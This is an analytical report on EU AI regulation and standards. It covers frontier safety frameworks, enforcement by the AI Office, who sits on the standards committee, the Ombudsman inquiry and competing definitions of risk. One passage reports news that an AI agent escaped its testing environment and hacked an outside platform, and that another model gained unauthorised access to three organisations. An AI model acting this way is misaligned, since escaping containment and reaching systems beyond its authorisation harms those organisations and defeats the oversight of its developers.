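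Research groups that don't sell models do similar work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what an imaginary developer's complete framework could look like. The draft is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and also draws on *Common Elements* and SB 53. A smaller company could start from it instead of copying a competitor's framework, and a regulator could use it to see what a competitor's framework leaves out.

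Formal standards for general-purpose models are much less advanced. The AI Act provides for harmonised standards for these models, and lets providers rely on the Code only until such standards exist. But the Commission's request of June 2025 concerns high-risk systems, and none of the drafts under it implements the duties for general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the Commission has begun to prepare a separate request. The Code allows signatories to use international standards as far as these cover its provisions. That may help with cybersecurity, for which standards have existed for decades. NIST's November draft on uplift is probably the closest thing to a common method for measuring how much a model helps a novice with biology, but it is guidance and still open to change.

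### Thresholds that developers set themselves

A developer that sets its own thresholds can put them just above the level its next model will reach. The Code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, but a developer could satisfy this by adding a higher tier whenever a model reaches the existing one. It would still have to justify to the AI Office why the risk at the lower tier was acceptable.

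Published frameworks give the critics some support. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI set a threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. It is reassuring that two competitors chose nearly the same threshold, but neither quantified "significant", so each also decided when its own model had reached it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Under SB 53, a developer may loosen its thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification.

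There is also evidence that such thresholds can restrain a company. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. The Code's safety margin is meant to ensure the same response to uncertain results. However, Anthropic could still release its model. A threshold that required a long delay while competitors went ahead would be a better test.

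Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

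The spokesman was responding to incidents over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes two of them. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

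The AI Office has thus shown that it will not simply accept what developers choose to disclose, but not yet that it can correct a threshold that is too lenient. The steps reported up to late November were requests for information, not fines or recalls, and they came after the harm. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. The AI Office has begun to work out who should do such checks, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

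The AI Office may not have authority over the incidents that prompted its questions. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Signatories of the Code have voluntarily promised to manage risks throughout development, but this cannot extend the law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly cover models that a developer uses only internally, and require the developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months.

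## The case against leaving questions of rights to private standards bodies

Under all four approaches, a company or a committee usually has to decide how much error or discrimination is acceptable. Critics object most strongly to this in the European Union, where a committee's text can gain legal effect. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and until now EU law has relied on their harmonised standards mainly for physical safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the European trade union confederation, asked the group: "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?"

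### A choice that arithmetic cannot settle

The applicant-ranking software shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 applicants have no career break and 400 of them are qualified, while 200 have a career break and 40 of them are qualified. In both groups, the software shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the others, so by that measure it treats the groups alike.

But the software shortlists 38 per cent of people without career breaks and only 24 per cent of those with them. The second rate is 63 per cent of the first, so the software fails the 80 per cent rule of thumb the company chose. To pass, it could shortlist 13 more people with career breaks, at least five of them unqualified, or drop 80 people without them. A statistician can calculate all this but has no professional basis for choosing between equal error rates and similar shortlisting rates. Critics argue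 that such choices belong to legislators, whom voters can remove, or to judges, who have to give reasons in public.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies. In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt explained why those bodies cannot easily avoid the problem. If a committee decides what fairness requires, it makes a political choice without a mandate, but if it writes down only what everyone already accepts, it leaves the hard questions to developers. The European draft on risk management leaves them to developers when it lets providers set their own limits.

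Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, apply the argument to Article 10 of the Act, which requires "appropriate" practices for detecting and reducing bias in data. By then JTC 21 had approved two documents on data quality and bias. Neither was a full standard, and both avoided the disputed question of what bias is. Davis and Schmidt doubt that the committee can reach consensus while the methods are unsettled. They also see a risk that the standards will be either too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems they have to cover.

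Products that meet the EU's requirements carry the CE mark, and *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that they can then be traded throughout Europe without restrictions. One committee's lenient decision about bias could therefore affect job applicants in every member state.

Delegating decisions to experts is not always undemocratic. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* mentions central banks, which set interest rates without asking voters. It objects instead to corporate dominance of standards bodies, the lack of public oversight and the high cost of participation. The comparison with central banks supports the critics, because many central banks publish accounts of their meetings and bar their governors from working for commercial banks while in office. JTC 21 does not publish its minutes, and many of its experts work for companies that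 sell AI.

### What the EU's Court of Justice has decided

The critics' legal argument rests on two rulings. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the stone beneath it contained pyrite, which can make stone swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. However, the Irish court did not have to use the standard to decide whether the supplier had broken the contract.

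According to the ruling, a private body writes the standard, but the Commission must subject that work to "detailed monitoring". The Court did not specify how detailed the monitoring must be or whether the public may see the drafts. It left open whether a court could annul a standard that violates fundamental rights.

In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law. The ruling concerned requests to the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents law. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN to provide them for free.

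*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from the European Ombudsman to the Commission, points out that the Court's 2024 ruling also took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard, and that the ruling therefore does not apply to them. It says it must refuse to release drafts and minutes because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

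The Commission is probably right that the ruling does not cover drafts, since the Court relied on people's need to know the law that applies to them. But the exception for commercial interests does not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. People might have a strong interest in seeing how a rule on discrimination is written while they can still influence it. No court has yet decided whether that interest is strong enough to override the exception.

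By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286, the quality management standard, became part of EU law when it was cited in October 2026. A member of the public can rely on the 2024 ruling to ask the Commission for the text, but not for the minutes that might explain why the committee chose its wording.

### Paying to read and paying to take part

The German standards body charges at least €173.40 for the draft standard on risk management. That is a trivial sum for a software company but not for somebody who has just been turned down for a job. The consumer organisation ANEC wants controlled read-only access to harmonised standards, in several languages.

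Standards bodies would lose some of their income if access to standards were free. Replacing it with public money would be a modest price for being able to read the law. If the companies on the committees made up the difference instead, the bodies would depend even more on the industry whose influence worries the critics.

Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry without joining the national standards body, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But by then a working group has usually spent many months on the text, and some countries close their consultation before the overall deadline.

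Taking part from the beginning costs more. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants pay a membership fee to a national body and can then ask to join its delegation. A company with branches in several countries can do this in each of them. One unnamed expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

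That anecdote shows how a chair who judges consensus by listening to the room could mistake one company's view for a widely shared one, though not how often this happens. The national votes that follow are a safeguard, but the seven people would still have helped write the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, notes that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame".

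### Who sits on the committee

There are two counts of JTC 21's participants, and they seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory's count | The committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Looked online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part | Asked participants about themselves, including which interests they represent |
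| Number of people | 143 | Not given in the Commission's summary |
| Result | 55 per cent from companies and consultancies, 16 per cent from universities and think tanks, 9 per cent from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and universities, or independent |

Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each employed four of them. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones.

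The group could not count people who don't mention the committee online. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300. If there were 300, the 78 people found from companies and consultancies would make up 26 per cent of the committee, or more if the search missed some. Consultants also have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so they may be overrepresented in the sample. The count is good evidence that several large companies each send more than one person, but weaker evidence that business has a majority.

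The questionnaire could reach people who never post on LinkedIn, but its result is even harder to judge. The European Commission reports it in one sentence, without the number of replies or a figure for each group. The full results are on a platform that requires a login. ETUC's newsletter lists the questions, which also covered gender, experience and familiarity with fundamental rights, but gives no percentages. People who cared about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to reply.

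Both counts could be accurate. If every consultant in the campaigners' sample had described themselves as independent, the companies' share would be 38 per cent, and the other 62 per cent could fall into the questionnaire's remaining categories. The disagreement may therefore be largely about whom consultants represent. Only their client lists could settle that, and consultants do not have to publish them.

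In January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026, it cited the questionnaire to support the opposite conclusion without explaining the change, though it noted that it had no official statistics.

Neither count measures influence, because an expert who attends every meeting and writes half a clause counts the same as one who registered and never came. Organisations other than large companies hold some of the most important roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small firms also sell AI, so their interests may differ from those of the people their products affect. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November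 2025, and the civil society groups there included 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

Public money pays for some of this participation. The EU has four officially supported organisations, which received the following average amounts a year for all their work on standards:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants per year |
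|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Together the grants come to about €4.2 million. They cover everything from toys to machinery, and the Commission gives no separate figure for AI. It says that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of skills. Other civil society groups can apply for support from projects such as StandICT.eu.

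Money alone may not bring more people into standards work. In slides for staff at Lund University, White and Larsson (2025) say academics should take part much more than they do, and blame the low involvement of civil society partly on opportunity costs. A researcher who works on a standard has less time for publications, which usually count for more in an academic career. ANEC also says consumers have limited representation in many national committees.

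### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It had already asked the Commission for the minutes of the working group on risk and quality management and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, but had not yet received a reply. The Commission later replied that it did not hold either the minutes or the affiliations.

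The complaint argued that the Commission should apply rules like those for its own expert groups, publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She also challenged its earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them, a position that seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

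In its more careful reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and assess the final texts. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but they have no vote and draft nothing. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. For the final assessment of the AI standards, the Commission planned to rely on its own experts rather than the outside consultants it can use for such work.

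The Commission conceded little on transparency. Members of the expert groups that advise it on policy must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying this rule to the committee would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts of interest, but not to keep affiliations secret. A Microsoft engineer could still take part if the public knew who employed them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. This may be a concern about publishing drafts, which the national bodies can sell, but hardly about publishing a list of employers.

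The Commission also revealed that it could not itself see who employed the experts, because the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. Officials who attend the meetings will know many of the participants, but the Commission could not use the platform's list to check whether the committee was balanced.

The reply corrected one of the campaigners' points. Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted the code of conduct as a general ban on revealing who takes part. The Commission quotes fuller wording, which applies when people use information from outside the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. The rule resembles the common practice of letting people repeat what they heard at a meeting without naming the speaker. Even so, one participant told the campaigners that the rules seemed broad enough to prevent discussion of who was on the committee.

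In April 2026, Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but found that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, noting that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters for all measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and made several suggestions. Her announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*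 (2026).

Both sides can cite this decision. It clears the Commission of mismanaging the present system, which undermines the claim that nobody supervises the standards bodies. It does not settle whether legislators should have given those bodies questions of rights at all, because that choice was political rather than administrative. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private.

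### Expertise, review and objections

Defenders of the system reply that writing the standards takes people who know how AI products work, and that most of them work in industry. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, so excluding company engineers would probably have made the delays worse. But knowing how to measure a shortlisting rate gives an engineer no special authority to decide which rate is fair. The need for expertise is a better reason to involve industry in writing test methods than in setting limits.

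The defenders also point out that the Commission makes the final decision, and there is evidence that it uses this power. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management duties. In 2025 it reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found that the text needed so many improvements that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission's checklist for the final assessment includes whether tests are reproducible and whether the text is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices.

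However, the Commission says its review may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and satisfies the law. If two definitions of fairness are both compatible with the Act, the Commission can therefore accept whichever one the committee chose. This is the kind of choice that worries the critics. If the standard instead leaves the choice to each provider, as the draft on risk management does, it seems to leave room for arbitrary choices.

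Governments and the European Parliament can object formally once the Commission has cited a standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. An objector thus has to persuade the institution that approved the standard to reverse its decision, and must show that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. Preferring another definition of fairness is not enough. Governments have more influence earlier, if their officials join the national committees.

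### What the critics would change

The easiest reform would be to publish each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients. This would not exclude anyone or reveal any drafts, and it would quickly show whether the campaigners' count or the questionnaire is more accurate. The Commission already publishes the membership of its own expert groups.

If a committee published all its minutes, engineers might become less willing to discuss weaknesses in their employers' products, and companies could move the real negotiations elsewhere. A short public account of the main disputes and how the committee resolved them would avoid much of this and still let outsiders see what was at stake.

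ANEC would keep the present system but give public institutions a stronger role in it. It made its proposals for the revision of the EU's standardisation regulation, for which the Commission published a draft in October 2026 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). ANEC wants the Commission to replace outside consultants with a permanent internal group of assessors from several disciplines. A lawyer who specialises in discrimination might notice a problem with a fairness measure that an engineer would miss. The Commission's decision to assess the AI standards itself is a step towards this, although the expertise it lists is mainly in AI and standardisation.

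Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards should require tests, documentation and public reports, and leave the ethical decision to people closer to where the system is used. For the ranking software, the provider would publish the error and shortlisting rates for each group, and the employer would decide whether they were acceptable. This approach suits a hospital or a city council that has to answer to the public. It is less convincing for a private employer, which has no more democratic mandate than CEN and may care mainly about filling the job.

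The Commission could instead write common specifications, which would make a public institution responsible for the whole text. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do this. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime.

ANEC's principle that standards should follow political decisions suggests a better way to divide the work. Legislators, or the Commission in its requests, would choose the definition of fairness for one use at a time, and perhaps the limit as well. The committee would then work out how to measure fairness. Hiring would be a sensible place to start, because legislators can draw on decades of discrimination law.

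## Whether the standards mean the same thing by risk

Even if legislators settled what counts as fair in hiring, companies would still have to assess the risk that their software is unfair. The main texts on AI risk define "risk" differently, so a company that follows one may sell a product that it could not sell under another.

### Three definitions

ISO 31000, the general guideline on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The organisation chooses the objectives, which might be profit, a good reputation or fair treatment of applicants. The effect can also be positive, so the possibility that a hiring tool will save recruiters more time than planned is part of the risk, although managers usually call it an opportunity.

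The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It does not define harm, so the standards have to. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, from CEN-CENELEC, defines harm to include injury, damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. The provider's own legal costs and the time that recruiters save do not count.

Even the European drafts differ slightly. In the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC counted damage to property or the environment as harm only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. An AI system that wipes a company's archive therefore causes harm under the other draft, but under this one only if the loss can affect people in one of those ways.

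A rights-based view starts from what each person is entitled to. The law may limit a qualified right only for a legitimate aim and no further than necessary. If an employer's software rejects older applicants because of their age without a lawful reason, faster replies for a thousand younger applicants do not make up for it.

| | ISO 31000 | AI Act | Rights-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risk is | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | The probability and severity of harm | The possibility of interfering with someone's rights |
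| Whose loss counts | The organisation's, and other people's if its objectives include them | That of people whose health, safety or rights the system affects | That of each person whose rights are at stake |
| Role of benefits | Part of the risk itself | Outside the definition, though they may influence what is acceptable | Cannot justify an interference that the law forbids |

### How HUDERIA assesses rights

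The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) turns the rights-based view into a procedure for companies and public authorities. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. HUDERIA covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, its Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later. HUDERIA has no legal effect, and countries that have joined the Council's AI convention may use all, part or none of it.

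The method has four elements:

1. **Context.** The team describes the system and looks for features of its purpose, design and use that make harm more likely. It then decides whether the system needs a fuller assessment and whether anyone should build or use it at all.
2. **Consultation.** The team asks the people whom the system may affect. Its members also consider what their own backgrounds might lead them to overlook.
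3. **Assessment.** For each possible harm, the team considers how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether anyone can reverse it, and how probable it is.
4. **Mitigation.** The team prefers to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation. Compensation comes last.

Assessors also look at exposure, meaning the share of a group that the system harms. A system may harm few members of a minority but a large share of them. The supporting materials give examples to help a team judge size. A tool that sorts 10,000 job applicants a year for a regional employment agency affects a "moderate" number of people, and an identity platform for over 50 million people affects a "very large" number.

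HUDERIA is less strict than a pure rights-based view. In the first element, the project team asks both whether the system is incompatible with human rights and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. If the team finds the system incompatible and decides against it, the assessment ends. But HUDERIA does not list incompatible uses, and it lets the authorities or the project team choose the scoring method.

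HUDERIA also has more in common with the European drafts than the definitions suggest. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 uses similar measures of severity and calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a recruitment system. HUDERIA's wider scope matters more for a system such as a news feed, which might damage public debate without harming any one reader very much.

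### One hiring tool, three verdicts

Suppose the company behind the applicant-ranking software adds a feature that rejects weak applications automatically. Each year, 1,800 qualified younger people and 200 qualified older people apply through it. Recruiters who check its decisions find that it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the younger group (90 people) and 20 per cent of the older group (40 people). The company's lawyers estimate a 1 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost €500,000. Engineers could cut the error rate for older applicants to 8 per cent (16 people) for €50,000.

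If the company applies ISO 31000 with purely financial objectives, it multiplies 1 per cent by €500,000 and gets an expected cost of €5,000 a year. Even if the fix removed that cost completely, it would take ten years to pay for itself, so the company leaves the software as it is.

Under the AI Act's definition, the company has to consider the 130 rejected people instead. Suppose it has set a limit of 10 per cent wrongful rejections in any age group. The older group's rate exceeds that limit, so the company must fix the feature before selling it. If the fix lowers the rate to 8 per cent, the remaining risk meets the criterion and the sale can go ahead.

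A team using HUDERIA might still object because, after the fix, the software wrongly rejects 16 older applicants, six more than if it treated both groups alike. With only 200 older applicants, the gap could be due to chance, so the team would need more data to explain it. But if the software marks people down for old graduation dates and the company has no lawful justification, the team can conclude that the feature is incompatible with the right not to suffer discrimination. The company then has to remove the cause or drop automatic rejection, however much time the feature saves.

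The verdicts differ because the first method counts the company's losses, the second counts harm to applicants but allows some of it, and the third tests whether the remaining harm is lawful. The first verdict also depends on how likely victims are to sue, so a purely financial assessment works worst where discrimination is hardest to see. If the chance of a lawsuit were 15 per cent, the expected cost would be €75,000 a year and the company would pay for the fix, although the discrimination would be no worse.

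The second verdict is less secure than it looks, because the company chose the limit. Before the fix, the software passes 95 per cent of qualified younger applicants and 80 per cent of qualified older ones. The second rate is 84 per cent of the first, which would meet an 80 per cent rule. A company that compared error rates for the same 2,000 people would find that the software wrongly rejects qualified older applicants four times as often as younger ones, at 20 per cent against 5 per cent.

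### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in the overall objectives of their management systems, but did not explain them further. According to Smith, the AI Office had already indicated in May 2024, five months after the standard came out, that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act.

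The enquiry draft of EN 18286 shows what the Commission probably had in mind. One clause covers risks to the management system itself, such as a shortage of trained staff. Another covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a note warns against confusing the two. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, combines consequences for the company, individuals and society in one risk assessment.

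The law firm CMS is more optimistic about the gap. It expects that most organisations "can adapt rather than rebuild", because the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. In their notes, the drafters describe the clauses on leadership, policy and objectives as modified versions of the ISO/IEC 42001 text, with criteria based on the purpose of the regulation.

However, the draft mostly matches whole clauses, such as "Support" with "Support", which does not show that their requirements are equivalent. It lists no counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the clause on operation and control, which includes monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A certified company may therefore be able to keep its training records and internal audits but still need new procedures for these duties.

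The definitions are easier to reconcile. A company can adopt "no unlawful discrimination" as an objective under ISO 31000, treat it as a limit that no saving can override, and reach the same conclusion about the hiring tool as the team using HUDERIA. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, which prevents a certified company from ignoring applicants.

This shows that a company can close the gap, but it could also accept the risk to the 40 older applicants and still obtain a certificate. The Commission was therefore right not to treat the standard as sufficient for Article 17, though CMS is probably right that a certified company has a useful head start.

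### Scales, matrices and thresholds

Whichever definition they use, many assessors compare risks with a matrix. They rate likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiply the two ratings and compare the result with thresholds. A company might accept risks that score up to 6, ask a senior manager to decide on those that score from 8 to 12, and prohibit any that score 15 or more.

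On a five-point scale, one assessor might rate the wrongful rejection of older applicants 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity. Multiplying these gives a score of 12, so a manager may approve the feature. A colleague who agrees on every fact about the software but considers the loss of a job more serious might rate the severity 4. The score is then 16, which is too high for the feature to be approved.

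A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company's lowest likelihood band covers probabilities below 10 per cent, its next covers 10 to 50 per cent, and one severity band covers harm to between 100 and 1,000 people. A 12 per cent chance of harming 110 people then scores higher than a 9 per cent chance of harming 900. On average, the first would harm about 13 people and the second 81.

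*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Where severe harms are rare and mild ones frequent, as is often the case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance. These faults arise even if the assessors know the true probabilities, so any disagreement between assessors adds to them.

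Likelihood terms add to the disagreement because people interpret them differently. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers interpreted terms such as "very likely" in sentences from United Nations climate reports. Their interpretations often differed from the official definitions, even when they could look those up. Showing the numerical range beside each term made the interpretations more consistent. A company could easily do the same with its own likelihood scale.

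HUDERIA permits matrices, numerical calculations and fixed rules. It suggests that any scoring method may account for both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. If a method multiplies severity by the number of people affected, these two cases can get the same score, since 5 times 1 equals 1 times 5. A fixed rule can avoid this problem, for example by sending any irreversible harm to the board whatever its score.

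The European drafts do not require a matrix either, though the draft of EN 18286 requires a provider's test plans to include numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures for accepting results. That draft also allows severity to be rated without a number, which is sensible for a harm such as humiliation but makes the rating harder for another assessor to check.

### How far assessors agree

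There is little direct evidence on whether different assessors give an AI system the same risk score. The closest recent study, *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), concerns the earlier step of deciding which legal requirements deal with AI risks at all. It broke Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 111 candidate requirements and kept 87 after excluding permissions, duties of the Commission and similar items. Four AI specialists then independently classified each of the 87 as mainly about a process, a document or an AI-specific risk.

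The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Overall agreement was 0.69, a level conventionally called substantial. Agreement was highest for documents, at 0.73, and lowest for AI risks, at 0.61, where one pair of raters reached only 0.46.

The study's conditions favoured agreement. The raters worked at the same institution, had similar backgrounds and practised on 21 of the requirements, revising their instructions until they agreed well enough. Assessors at rival companies using different scales would probably agree less, especially since they would also have to estimate probabilities. This is an inference, because nobody in the study scored a risk.

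Assessors could agree closely and still be wrong. As Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge, people who share a profession may share its blind spots. Four engineers might all give a low rating to a harm that an older applicant or a discrimination lawyer would consider serious. HUDERIA uses mixed teams and consultation to counter this, and these may well reduce agreement at first while improving the assessment.

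### Risk sources and the meaning of "robust"

A shared list of things that can go wrong would at least give assessors the same starting point. Schnitzer and colleagues used the raters' notes to derive 40 sources of risk that the Act implicitly addresses. Seventeen concern data, 13 concern how people and AI systems interact, and 10 are technical, including cyberattacks. An assessor using the list for the hiring tool would look for unrepresentative data, recruiters who trust the software too much, and bias that reinforces itself if the company retrains the software on its own past decisions.

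Only 27 of the 87 requirements mainly addressed AI risks, while 40 concerned processes and 20 concerned documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, fell into the process category. The Act thus requires providers to look for risks but leaves them to work out what most of those risks are. The 40 sources are a minimum, and they omit some familiar problems, such as a model that behaves in unexpected new ways.

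The list also includes "lack of robustness", which assessors can interpret very differently. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 is as vague about robustness as about accuracy, with no metrics or thresholds. It argues that the word means little until the provider specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand.

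They illustrate this with two earlier studies of software that detects disease in medical images. Researchers tested a kidney cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. Another team trained a tuberculosis system on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both used the same measure of how well the software separated sick from healthy patients, but a good result under attack would not show that the software works in another country, or vice versa.

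The hiring tool has the same problem. The company might call it robust because its overall accuracy barely changes when applicants use a different file format. An equality body might want to know whether the error rate for older applicants stays stable when the tool moves to an industry with a different mix of ages. Until the two agree on how to test robustness, they cannot agree on the probability of harm, even if they use the same definition of risk.

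Tamponi and colleagues, like Bisconti and Galisai, want standards for particular fields to supplement the general ones. Their field standards would list the relevant disturbances. They also want the European standards bodies to maintain a collection of recommended tests, to which providers could propose additions. A standard for hiring could require results by age group and a test on employers whose data the provider did not use for training. It would make assessments easier to compare, though providers might lobby for the tests they already pass.

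### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could find out how much the definitions of risk affect assessments by giving, say, 12 teams the same hiring tool, documentation and test data. Four teams would use ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 31000, four the European draft on risk management, and four HUDERIA. Each team would record its criteria and scores before deciding whether the tool may go on sale.

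If teams with the same text reached the same verdict and teams with different texts did not, that would strongly support the Commission's concern about definitions. If teams disagreed just as much within each group, better scoring methods would matter more than a common definition. In a second round, the organisers could give all 12 teams the same limit on wrongful rejections. Any remaining disagreement would then come from how the teams estimate risk or from objections that no limit can resolve. Testing a single hiring tool would not be enough, because teams might agree much more closely about a medical device with decades of accident data.

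A simpler study could follow companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as they adopt EN 18286, to test whether they can adapt rather than rebuild. If most of them only have to add procedures for incidents and monitoring, CMS is right. If many have to replace criteria that protected the company with criteria that protect applicants, the difference the Commission identified matters in practice.

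## Whether transparency standards yield information people can use

The 12 teams in the proposed experiment on definitions of risk would all start with the same documentation, but in practice an assessor sees only what the provider has written down and agrees to show. Readers also need different things, so a disclosure that helps a regulator can be useless to a rejected applicant.

### Who needs to know what

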